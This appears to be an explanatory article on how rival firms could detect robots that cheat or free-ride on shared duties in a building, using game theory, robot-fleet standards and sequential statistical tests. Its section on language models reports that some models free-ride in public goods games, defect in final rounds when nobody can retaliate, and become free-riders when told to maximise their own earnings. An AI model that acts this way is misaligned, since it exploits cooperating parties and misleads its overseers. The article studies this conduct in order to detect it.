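# Detecting cheats and free-riders among autonomous machines owned by competing firms

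## What counts as cheating when rival firms' machines share a building?

When competing firms share a building, detecting cheats and free-riders among their autonomous machines means identifying which robots or software agents break the common rules, report work they never did, or leave shared work to others. The subject draws on robotics, computer security and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). Most of the evidence comes from theory, simulation and small trials, partly because few buildings yet contain machines owned by competing firms.

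*Towards a Society of Robots*, a September 2010 manuscript by the University of Pisa roboticists Bicchi, Fagiolini and Pallottino, imagines families sending personal robots to a mall to do the shopping. The mall would authenticate each robot and provide location beacons, maps and charging points. The robot would fill a cart from a list and wait in the queue. The three thought most of the technology was available or close, and saw the other robots as the major obstacle. Tens or hundreds of machines on separate errands would compete for "room, power, goods", probably causing traffic deadlocks, collisions and safety hazards.

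Their remedy was a set of common rules that the robots' makers and the mall's management would all accept. The rules had to work for any number of robots, of any make or size, and let machines come and go freely. Each robot would decide for itself from what it could sense nearby, with as little central authority as possible. This arrangement depends heavily on everyone following the rules, and the authors expected some robots to break them, through faults or malicious programming.

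They also defined misbehaviour exactly. For each robot i, the rulebook P supplies a model H<sub>i</sub> of how the robot's state may change over time. The state consists of the configuration q<sub>i</sub>, which for a vehicle includes its position, and the discrete state σ<sub>i</sub>, which is the manoeuvre under way. A robot misbehaves when the way (q<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>i</sub>) actually changes does not comply with H<sub>i</sub>. In a warehouse where every vehicle must give way to traffic on its right, a vehicle misbehaves if it keeps accelerating while the aisle on its right is occupied.

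Motive doesn't matter under this definition. A broken actuator, a malicious program and a vehicle that correctly follows left-hand traffic rules on a right-hand road are all treated the same. The definition also covers only movement. Bicchi and colleagues assumed that the messages between robots are correct and that no robot colludes with another to justify a wrong move. This leaves out much of what rival firms might do to each other, because a robot can move correctly and still not do its share of the work.

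### Five firms and one map

In an invented example, firms A to E each run four robots in a shopping centre. Some deliver, some clean and some guard, but every robot must also regularly scan its stretch of floor for hazards and intruders and post the result to a map that all five firms use. The example draws on an idea from Loke (2021), who envisaged in *Designed to Cooperate* that separately owned robots would warn each other of hazards in shared public space.

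A scan takes time, battery charge and computing, but everyone benefits, since one posted report of a spill can keep all twenty robots out of it. Scanning is therefore a *shared duty*, meaning work that uses the resources of the machine doing it and benefits every operator in the building. Delivering firm A's parcels is not a shared duty. The *operator* is the firm that owns or runs a machine and gains or loses by its conduct, and it may well not be the manufacturer.

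A *free-rider* is a machine or operator that benefits from a shared duty but does less than its agreed part. A machine or operator can fall short only if the five firms have agreed on a quantity, such as one scan every ten minutes. A *cheat* is a machine or operator that breaks an agreed rule or reports falsely in order to gain. A free-rider that hides its shortfall is also a cheat. To *defect*, in game theory, is to choose the action that benefits oneself at the others' expense. Defection needs no agreement, so a firm that never signed up to the scanning scheme can defect without cheating anyone. A *fault* is a failure of a sensor, motor, software or network that causes the same shortfall without anyone seeking to gain.

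### Four hard cases

Suppose a delivery robot from firm B stops in the lift doorway whenever a robot from firm C is waiting. If the building limits how long a robot may hold a lift, and B programmed the stops to delay C, B is cheating. It is not free-riding, because B isn't neglecting a shared duty. If the building has no such limit, B has merely defected, and the sensible response is to add one. A robot can also obstruct its rivals without physically blocking them. Open-RMF, open-source software for running robots from several vendors in one building, has a feature called a mutex group, which reserves a marked area for one robot at a time. According to the ROSCon slides *The State of Open RMF*, other robots must wait until the area is unlocked, whatever the traffic negotiation would otherwise allow, so a robot that was slow to release the lock would delay its rivals.

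A robot from firm D that posts scans it never made is the clearest cheat of the four. It might resend yesterday's "all clear" to save battery charge. The report is false, D gains, and D also free-rides on the others' scans. But a software error that resends an old file would put the same message on the map, and that would be a fault rather than cheating.

A robot that reads the hazard map but never adds to it is a free-rider if its operator agreed to contribute. Whether it is also a cheat depends on what counts as an "agreed rule". If the agreed share of scanning is itself a rule, every free-rider is a cheat. It is more useful to read the term narrowly and call a free-rider a cheat only if it hides its shortfall. This robot hides nothing, since anyone who opens the map can see the gap. If the agreement excuses machines that lack a suitable sensor, a robot without one is neither a free-rider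 nor a cheat.

A robot that makes its rounds and reports on time but misses a spill because its camera is dirty has an ordinary fault. VDA 5050 is an interface standard for mobile robots from VDA, the German car industry association, and the machinery association VDMA. Its current text, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), gives a dirty laser scanner as its example of a "WARNING", the mildest of four error levels. A robot in that condition may finish its current order and take new ones.

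Suppose firm E sees the warning every day for a month but doesn't clean the lens, because cleaning costs E money and the missed hazards mostly harm other people. E is now free-riding, even though the camera is no dirtier than before. If E also switches the warning off so that nobody else learns of it, E is cheating.

### The machine's conduct and the operator's intention

That last case shows why conduct and intention need separate inquiries. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the opening part of the ISO 4448 series on robots in public areas, says of the machines that "They have no agency." It adds that any agency one can infer lies with the fleet operators and with teleoperators, the people who steer robots from a distance. Investigators can establish what the robot did from positions, times and messages, but to establish why, they need to find out what people at the firm programmed,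 knew about, paid for or ignored. The evidence for that is in source code, maintenance records and instructions to staff, which a neighbouring robot's sensors cannot access.

Machine learning widens the gap between a robot's conduct and its owner's intention. If firm B trains its delivery software with a score for fast deliveries and no score for scans, the software may end up skipping scans even though nobody at B decided that it should. The robot is still free-riding. B's intention is unclear until B finds out, and what B does next is strong evidence of it.

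The other firms often don't need to know whether a robot is broken or malicious before they respond. They can route their robots around a blocked lift, or give D's stretch of floor to somebody else, on evidence of conduct alone. Bicchi and colleagues used "intruder" for any misbehaving robot, broken or malicious, which is reasonable when the aim is to prevent a collision. But conduct alone is a poor basis for a fine or an expulsion, unless the firms have agreed beforehand that an operator pays for every shortfall, whatever its cause. Bicchi and colleagues also warned against treating a robot as malevolent when it merely behaves differently and threatens nobody.

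Serious harm does not prove cheating. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto reportedly knocked down a 16-month-old child and ran over him (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). An event like that requires an inquiry into what the machine did, whether or not anyone stood to gain.

### Movement, reports, effort and outcomes

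An observer in the shopping centre has four kinds of thing to watch, and each calls for its own method.

Movement is the easiest behaviour to observe from outside. Firm C's robots can use their own sensors to measure where B's robot is and whether it gave way, without B's help. Firms can write traffic rules as exact models, so a program on one robot (a local monitor) can compare a neighbour's path with the paths the rules permit. However, the monitor has a limited view, and the neighbour may be reacting to something around a corner.

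Reports are easy to produce and plentiful, but they come from the party with an interest in them. Under VDA 5050, for example, the robot sends a message about its state at least every 30 seconds. It determines when it has passed a waypoint, marks its own actions as "FINISHED", and reports its own entry into a forbidden zone. A single owner has little reason to worry about this, but rivals need somebody to audit the reports by comparing a sample of them with evidence from another source.

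Effort means the minutes, battery charge and hours of sensor use a machine put into the duty. It comes closest to what the firms agreed on, because free-riding is defined by work not done. It is also the hardest to observe, because the records are inside the robot or on the operator's servers, and a competitor could learn a lot about a firm's business from them. The other firms must either get access to those records or infer the effort from something they can see.

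The centre ultimately cares about outcomes, such as whether a spill went onto the map or a parcel came late. But outcomes depend partly on luck. If nothing was spilled on a stretch of floor all week, it looks the same whether a robot scanned it a thousand times or never. Drawing conclusions from outcomes therefore takes many observations and some statistics.

The table sets the four cases against the four kinds of evidence.

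| Case | Movement | Reports | Effort | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks the lift | Stands in the doorway longer than loading takes | May be accurate | Nothing unusual | Rival's deliveries run late |
| Robot posts scans it never made | Normal, or misses the stretch altogether | Complete and on time | No scanning | Hazards stay off the map |
| Robot reads the map and never adds to it | Normal | None | No scanning | Hazards stay off the map |
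| Robot has a dirty camera | Normal | Complete and on time, perhaps with a warning | Full | Hazards stay off the map |

Someone who sees only reports and outcomes may be unable to tell the invented scans from the dirty camera, because in both cases the messages arrive on time and the spills go unrecorded. Knowing how much effort the machine made would distinguish the two, but that is the information firm D can most easily withhold.

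### How much sharing exists in 2026

Robots have patrolled shopping centres for over a decade, but none of the reports cited here describes rival firms' robots sharing a duty. The American manufacturer Knightscope dates its first deployment, at a mall in Silicon Valley, to 2015. It later signed a contract for five robots at a New York property, according to *Knightscope Signs 5-Robot Deal at NYC Mall*, and OODA Loop reported another of its machines on the pavements of Crocker Park, an open-air mall in Ohio. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal* describes a single robot that began a public trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus station in June 2026, under the one company that manages security there. 안 and 최 (2026) reported in *주차장까지 등장한 '중국산 신입'*, for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, that a humanoid robot started directing cars in the car park of a city shopping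 mall at the end of November 2026. Its developers hope the three-week trial will lead to security work.

Singapore has gone further with mixed fleets. Open-RMF grew out of work that began in 2018, funded by the country's health ministry and aimed mainly at hospitals. Changi General Hospital and its partners later tested several kinds of robots on the same passenger lifts in Galen, a commercial building. The project's current plan, *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*, lists hospitals, airports, malls, hotels and libraries as sites of pilots or deployments, without distinguishing between the two.

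A hospital that buys robots from five vendors, however, is still a single operator. If its cleaning robots skip their scans, its own delivery robots run into the undetected spills, so the hospital has a strong reason to fix the problem. A firm is tempted to free-ride when it keeps the savings and another firm bears the damage. Studying a mixed fleet under one owner can therefore reveal a lot about whether the machines can work together technically, but very little about whether competing firms would cheat.

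### What the standards and software contain

VDA 5050 is the most detailed of the shared interfaces. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, connects robots of different makes to "a single control system". It explicitly excludes traffic logic, cybersecurity, and the division of responsibility among operators and others. It has fields for errors and zone violations, but the robot fills them in, and the standard contains no procedure for testing whether the entries are true.

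Open-RMF is closer to the situation of rival firms, because each fleet keeps its own manager. According to the *RMF Core Overview* from OSRF, the foundation behind the software, every fleet manager must post its robots' expected routes to a common schedule. When two routes conflict, each manager proposes the routes it prefers and others that would accommodate its neighbours, and a third-party judge installed by the system integrator picks the best set. A participant with an urgent task may also post a conflict deliberately to force a negotiation, and the integrator can set the judge to favour high-priority robots. The overview describes no check on whether participants report their urgency and routes truthfully. A firm that exaggerated its urgency and misreported its routes could gain corridor space until someone noticed.

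Open-RMF does limit how uncooperative a fleet can be when it joins. Some fleets let the software direct their paths, others let it only pause and restart the robots, and "read only" fleets share their status but accept no control. OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space, since two would make deadlock almost impossible to avoid. This rule governs entry and provides no way to detect cheating afterwards. Experience with vendors suggests why it is needed. In Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, Gerkey of Open Robotics recalled getting "very limited information" from robot makers, though he left open whether the reason was technical limits or unwillingness.

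Rival firms with separate traffic systems would need those systems to negotiate directly with each other, which is planned for the last of the roadmap's six stages. One planned type of negotiator, called "stubborn", shares its robot's route but doesn't let others change it. The Open Robotics forum lists a proof of concept from May 2026 on "command-feedback integrity", which concerns checking what machines report but is some way from a working safeguard.

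The ISO 4448 series has the widest reach. It explicitly covers indoor paths in malls, and it allows for any number of public, commercial and private operators. But the 2024 document is an overview, and much of the rest of the series is unfinished. *Intelligent transport systems*, a project entry at the German standards body DIN, lists part 2, on operational concepts, as a working draft begun in October 2025. According to DIN, work on part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks during a journey, began in May 2026. ISO lists part 3 as an approved work item. The planned parts also include a journey data recorder and procedures to follow after a crash. A recorder could supply good evidence about a blocked lift, though someone would still have to decide what it meant. ISO's *Robotics* framework for building infrastructure, a separate project registered in November 2025, is to cover lifts, doors,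 monitoring systems and the management of shared space.

As of 2026, none of the three includes a way to detect cheating, but they do carry data that an investigator could use. If D's robot posts a scan of the east corridor at noon and its position log puts it in the loading bay then, D would have to explain the discrepancy. In VDA 5050 and Open-RMF, however, the position normally comes from the robot or its fleet manager, as the scan report does, so comparing them will catch only an operator that falsifies one and forgets to change the other.

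## When do machines gain by free-riding, and has it been observed?

Whether firm D has a reason to fake a scan depends on what a real scan costs D and how much of the benefit D receives. Economists study this choice with the *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund and everyone shares the proceeds equally, including those who paid nothing.

Suppose each of the five firms has agreed to provide one robot-hour of scanning a day. Each hour costs the firm that provides it 1 unit of money and produces 3 units of benefit by preventing accidents and delays. The firms share that benefit equally, so each receives 0.6. If all five scan, each receives 3, pays 1 and nets 2. If D alone skips its hour, the other four hours bring every firm 2.4. D nets the full 2.4 because it pays nothing, while each of the others pays 1 and nets 1.4. If nobody scans, each firm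 gets 0.

The table gives D's net result for the day.

| Number of other firms that scan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D scans | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| D skips | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Whatever the others do, D gains 0.4 by skipping its hour, because it saves 1 and loses only the 0.6 that the hour would have returned to it. The other four firms lose 2.4 in total. The same reasoning applies to every firm, and if all five skip, each gets 0 instead of 2.

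Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who had language models play a version of this game, write the payoff of player i as

π<sub>i</sub> = (e − c<sub>i</sub>) + α(c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>N</sub>)/N

Here e is what each player starts with, c<sub>i</sub> is what player i contributes, N is the number of players and α is the factor by which the fund multiplies contributions. The dilemma exists when α lies between 1 and N, as in the shopping centre, where α is 3 and N is 5. If only two firms shared the 3 units, each would get back 1.5 for every hour it contributed, so skipping would leave it worse off. Similarly, a firm that receives more than a third of the benefit gets back more than it contributes, so it would scan even if nobody else did. The temptation to skip is greatest for firms that benefit little from the map, such as one whose robots spend most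 of the day in its own storeroom.

### Why repetition needs observation

The robots scan every day, so D also has to consider how skipping today would affect its later payoffs. Suppose each firm scans until it learns that some firm has skipped, and then stops for good. Let δ be the probability that the arrangement lasts another day. A firm that always scans can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). A firm that skips gets 2.4 once and nothing afterwards. Scanning is at least as good whenever δ is 1/6 or more, so even an arrangement that is expected to be fairly short can deter D from skipping.

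That calculation assumes the others find out the same day. If they take k days, D collects 2.4 on each of those days, and it does at least as well by scanning only if δ<sup>k</sup> is at least 1/6. With δ at 0.9, D gains by skipping only if the others take 18 days or more to notice. If they never notice, D gains by skipping however long the firms expect to share the building.

The firms also need to know who skipped. When D skips, firm A's net result falls from 2 to 1.4. In this simple arithmetic, A can tell that some firm did not scan, but not which one. In a real building, A's results also vary with luck, so A might not even learn that much. If A stops scanning in response, it hurts B, C and E as much as D. And if D's robot was merely broken, the arrangement collapses even though nobody cheated.

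A known end date gives machines a different reason to free-ride. If the firms' contracts all expire on Friday, a machine can safely skip its scan that day because nobody can retaliate on Saturday. Once everyone expects Friday's scans to be skipped, scanning on Thursday can't secure cooperation on Friday, so machines have no reason to scan on Thursday either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

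A machine that can observe its partner still needs software that responds sensibly. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of foraging robots that sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot was released five times faster if its partner came over and waited beside it, but the partner lost foraging time. Each robot kept the same partner and had an input recording how often that partner had helped. Small neural networks, evolved through random mutation and selection, controlled the robots. In ten simulations of 2,000 generations each, the robots hardly ever helped, and how much a robot helped did not depend on how often its partner had helped it.

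Reciprocity would have been advantageous once enough robots practised it. When the researchers deliberately bred a reciprocating controller and added about one copy per generation, it survived in all 15 simulations. But a selfish controller was at least 15 mutations away from an efficient reciprocating one, and the intermediate versions foraged badly. An engineer can directly write a rule to stop sharing the map with firms that stop scanning, but a firm that trains its software by trial and error has less reason to expect such a rule to emerge.

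### Shared security

An extra hour of guarding against intruders doesn't always make everyone safer. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases, in which protection depends on the guards' total effort, on the weakest guard, or on the best one.

The first case is total effort, where the chance of catching a thief depends on the total hours of patrol and each extra hour helps less than the one before. Suppose firm A, which carries jewellery, will pay for more patrols until the total reaches eight hours, while each of the other four firms will pay only until the total reaches five. If firm B, one of the four, patrols for five hours, A needs to add only three. The total is then more than B would pay for, so B cuts its hours and A makes up the difference. This continues until A does all eight hours and the other four free-ride.

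Now suppose each firm guards one of five entrances, and intruders choose the least guarded one. If E guards its entrance for three hours, A gains nothing by guarding its own for eight. The firm that wants the least protection sets the level for everybody. Nobody free-rides here, because a firm that cuts its hours below the others' also lowers its own protection. The centre can still be badly guarded, since E ignores what an extra hour would be worth to A. All five firms may even end up not guarding at all, because no firm gains by being the only one to guard.

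In the third case, one guard is enough. For example, a single robot with a thermal camera might be able to watch the whole loading bay. Suppose it costs 1 unit a day to run and is worth 1.5 a day to each of five firms. If firm A runs it, A nets 0.5 and the other four net 1.5 each. A won't withdraw it, because A would then get 0, and no other firm will pay for a second robot that adds nothing. One robot can therefore keep guarding indefinitely while the other four stay idle. The four firms free-ride on A, but making them guard as well would waste 4 units a day, so the firms would do better to take turns or split the cost.

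The firms need to monitor different things in each case. Where total effort matters, they need to know how many hours each machine works. At the entrances, they need to find the weakest guard. In the loading bay, they can ignore the idle robots but need to check that the one on duty is watching.

In *Bio-inspired True Coalition Formation on Intrusion Detection by Mobile Robots* (2009), Liang and Xiao asked a related question about when robots guard together. Three robots patrol a closed loop of length 3L at speed V, each with a detection range drawn at random between 0 and L. Intrusions appear one at a time at random points and last a random time with mean 1/μ. Only the robot or team that detects an intrusion first can stop it. After detecting it first, a lone robot stops it with probability 1/3, a pair with probability 1/2, and all three together with certainty. Team members split the reward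 equally.

A robot's strategy is a threshold: it seeks partners, at a cost, if its own range is below that value. Liang and Xiao looked for *evolutionarily stable* thresholds, meaning that once all the robots use one, no other threshold can spread. Their earlier work had shown that never seeking partners (a threshold of 0) is always stable, and that always seeking them (a threshold of L) is stable if the cost is low enough. Under either strategy, the robots are all separate or all together. A pair can work alongside a lone robot only if some threshold between 0 and L is stable. If that threshold were half of L, all three would team up one time in eight, two would team up three times in eight, and no team would form the rest of the time.

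Whether a stable threshold exists depends on V/(Lμ), the ratio of the distance a robot covers during an average intrusion to the longest possible detection range. When this ratio is close to zero, a robot with threshold w among robots with threshold y earns roughly aw² + bw + c, where a is negative and a and b both depend on y. The robot earns the most at w = −b/(2a), so y is stable exactly when −b/(2a) = y. Liang and Xiao derived longer conditions for medium and large ratios.

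No robot idles in this game. A robot that stays out of a team keeps guarding alone and gets no share of the team's reward. Whoever stops the intruder also gets the whole reward, whereas in the shopping centre all five firms benefit when C's robot catches a thief. The model is therefore a theory of when guards join forces, and the loading-bay example is a better guide to when guards and idlers coexist.

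### Language models in public goods games

We can calculate that D would gain by free-riding, but we can't calculate from that what D's software will do if nobody has told it to scan or to skip. The closest evidence comes from experiments with language models playing these games in text. The games set no agreed quota, so a player that contributes little is strictly speaking defecting, though the experimenters usually call it free-riding.

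Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put seven copies of a model through 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven in one fund, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token, so the temptation to free-ride was stronger than in the shopping centre. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal.

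The researchers compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Share free-riding | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
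| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 5 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51.4% | 1 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69.3% | 5 |

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also reports less cooperation from reasoning models, and lower collective gains in groups that included OpenAI's o1. But the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates the results in the table, which show only that the reasoning models contributed less on average. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, two of the five variants had a single run each, and two others hardly free-rode at all.

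The 2026 studies cited here changed the game as well as the models, so none is a direct replication. The broadest, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer's identity explained more of this variation than reasoning ability, size or generation did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its "thinking" version 26.5 per cent, so reasoning made little difference there.

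Affonso also found large changes in cooperation between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive releases, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A firm that updates its robots' planning software could therefore unintentionally turn reliable contributors into free-riders, and neighbouring firms' records of those robots' past conduct would immediately be out of date.

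Some models stopped cooperating in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split against generous partners: in the last round, GPT 5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. With only ten runs per condition, this is weak evidence that either model would always do so. Still, a machine's good conduct over months of a contract may be poor evidence of how it will behave in the last week.

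### Habit, goals and generous partners

Players can contribute a little or a lot for reasons other than calculated gain. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with 3,950 plays of the *collective-risk game*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

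Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. This cooperation looks more like default behavior than a response to the stakes. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. Neutral wording without that goal had little effect on most models. Grok 4.20 kept contributing almost everything it had under either prompt.

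*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports the same effect in an ordinary four-player public goods game, where an instruction to maximise final earnings left contributions near zero. This may be the most important experimental result for rival firms, because a firm that tells its planning software to maximise the firm's profit may get a free-rider without mentioning the shared duty. The effect depends on the game, however. At a 90 per cent risk, Haiku and Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units even with the selfish goal. At that risk, contributing an equal share is also the most profitable choice if everyone else does the same.

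Generous partners encouraged free-riding. When grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average, and Haiku and Flash-Lite also contributed less than an equal share. If one of the five firms scans far more than it agreed to, the others' robots may scan less, even if nobody intended it.

Qwen3-235B's behaviour was harder to interpret. It usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of five Flash-Lite copies and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Flash-Lite copies always reached it. Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, which suggests a quirk tied to the round number and not an attempt to gain. From outside, it still looks like last-minute free-riding, and the other players lose the same amount either way.

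Huynh and colleagues also simulated players copying whichever model earns more. Within any one group, a player that contributes less than the others always earns more than they do, just as D earns 2.4 and the others 1.4. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 whose members met in random groups, copying favoured Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share. Five firms in one shopping centre resemble the smaller population. If each firm judges its software by whether it earns more than its neighbours', all five may move towards free-riding and end up poorer.

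Letting the models punish one another may not prevent free-riding. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, because the models often punished the wrong players, including the biggest contributors. The paper treats this as a secondary observation that needs replication.

### From text games to robots

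These experiments are relevant to a robot only if a similar model decides whether the robot does its duty. If a fixed timetable sends the robot out every ten minutes, the software makes no such decision, and any free-riding comes from whoever sets the timetable. If a language model plans the day's work, the results give good reason to expect the robot's contribution to depend on the model's developer, its version and its stated goal.

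These game experiments do not show how often robots would free-ride in a real building. The prompt states the costs and benefits, whereas a robot's planner would have to estimate what a scan is worth. A token contributed in a game always arrives, but a scan can fail because of a flat battery or a crowded corridor. Most importantly, the game's program records every contribution, so players cannot falsely claim to have contributed, and the experiments measure only open free-riding.

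The results also depend on details that should be irrelevant. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in five kinds of game. Listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to people's, but none finished close to them. After 9,115 runs, Bin Tareaf judged none of the findings transferable to other settings.

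Asking a model how it would behave cannot replace observing what it does. In Huynh and colleagues' study, three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked which choice would earn more at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Questioning firm D's planning software would therefore give only weak evidence about D's scans.

### How people instruct machines that act for them

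The goal matters, so it helps to know which goals people choose. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played the collective-risk game in groups of six, at a 90 per cent risk. Some played for themselves, others chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and a third set configured their own program. Nobody could change a program once the game had begun.

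*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, a 2021 preprint by Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, reports that groups of people playing for themselves reached the target in 8 of 12 games. Groups that chose a program to play for them succeeded in 13 of 15, and groups that configured one succeeded in 7 of 8. These samples are small, and one more failure among the groups that configured a program would have cut their success rate from 87.5 to 75 per cent. The participants were mainly university students, and the pandemic cut the sessions short.

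Of the 48 people who configured a program, only 8.3 per cent deliberately built a free-rider that never contributed. About 31 per cent built one that contributed 2 units every round, and 41 per cent built one that contributed more when the others contributed too little. In the preprint, most of those who chose a ready-made program said they wanted the group to succeed. The researchers suggest that choosing in advance works as a commitment because it removes the temptation to change course midway.

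A larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four, found a drawback to using programs. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game with a 50 per cent risk and a target of 80. People who used programs contributed in more rounds. But when the game allowed five sizes of contribution instead of three, groups using programs reached the target significantly less often than groups of people playing for themselves, which succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Programs couldn't adjust to a shortfall as precisely as people could. A group of machines can fail at a shared duty even though every owner meant to do their part, and the failure might look like free-riding to the other firms.

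People may also blame the machines too readily. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied groups of three people and three programs. According to the preprint, 80 per cent of the 15 people questioned from failed groups thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more. In a shopping centre, such a suspicion could easily lead to a false accusation.

These results probably overstate how cooperative rival firms would be. At a 90 per cent risk, a player who pays an equal share in a successful group keeps 20 units, while one whose refusal makes the group fail can expect only 4. Contributing is therefore in the player's own interest if the others do their part, which isn't true of the daily scan. Unlike the students, managers also answer to owners and compete with the other players. Terrucha and colleagues cite other research in which delegating to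 machines made people more selfish and more likely to cheat. In negotiation experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people designed agents that bargained more selfishly than people tend to in person.

### Reports from shared buildings

None of the field reports cited here describes competitors sharing a duty, so they don't show whether rival firms' robots in a shared building free-ride or do their share. A useful trial would need at least two competing operators, an agreed number of scans for each, and a record of the scans that neither operator controls.

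## How can a free-rider be told from a faulty or unlucky machine?

Even a complete record of the scans would need interpreting, because honest robots miss some scans and faults can look like desertion. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes simulated helicopter teams in which a scout was to fly ahead while two attackers landed and waited for its signal. In one run, an attacker never received the signal and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two helicopters carried on. Anyone watching only its position could have taken it for a free-rider, although it had nothing to gain by staying.

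Human observers quickly noticed such failures without knowing what had caused them, so Kaminka and Tambe gave their monitoring system one component to detect failures and another to diagnose them. The five firms in the shopping centre could likewise first check whether a robot misses more scans than bad luck can explain, and look for the cause only if it does.

### Weighing two explanations of one record

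Suppose an honest robot completes 95 per cent of its agreed scans, because crowds and flat batteries prevent the rest, and a free-rider completes 60 per cent. If firm D's robot misses a scan, it could be honest or free-riding, but the miss is eight times as probable if it is free-riding (0.40/0.05). A completed scan is 0.63 times as probable if it is free-riding (0.60/0.95).

If the checks are independent, the firms can multiply these ratios together. Two misses in ten scans give 8² × 0.63⁸, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence of free-riding. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score, where a missed scan adds ln 8 = 2.08 and a completed one subtracts 0.46.

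*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which gives a rule for when to stop checking. The firms start the score at zero and update it after each check. They find against the robot if the score reaches an upper limit U, clear it if the score falls to a lower limit L, and otherwise check again.

The limits depend on how many errors the firms will accept. Let a be the chance that they accuse an honest robot and b the chance that they clear a free-rider. Any record that takes the score to U is at least e<sup>U</sup> times as probable from a free-rider as from an honest robot. Adding up all such records, the chance of accusing a free-rider, 1 − b, must be at least e<sup>U</sup> times the chance of accusing an honest robot, a. So e<sup>U</sup> can be at most (1 − b)/a. The same argument for records that end in clearance shows that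 e<sup>L</sup> must be at least b/(1 − a). Wald's approximation treats both bounds as exact:

U = ln((1 − b)/a) and L = ln(b/(1 − a))

With 1 per cent false accusations and 5 per cent missed free-riders, U is ln 95 = 4.55 and L is ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99.

The average number of checks is the average final score divided by the average change per check. A free-rider's score rises on average by 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.556 per check. The score finishes at 4.55 in 95 per cent of tests and at −2.99 in the other 5 per cent, which averages 4.18. Dividing 4.18 by 0.556 gives 7.5, so the firms find a free-rider after about 8 checks and clear an honest robot after about 9.

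This calculation ignores *overshoot*, the amount by which the last step carries the score past the limit. Each miss adds 2.08, so the overshoot is often large, and the exact average for a free-rider is higher, about 9 checks. That is still far fewer than the 17 the firms would need to keep both errors within the same bounds if they fixed the number of checks in advance. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average.

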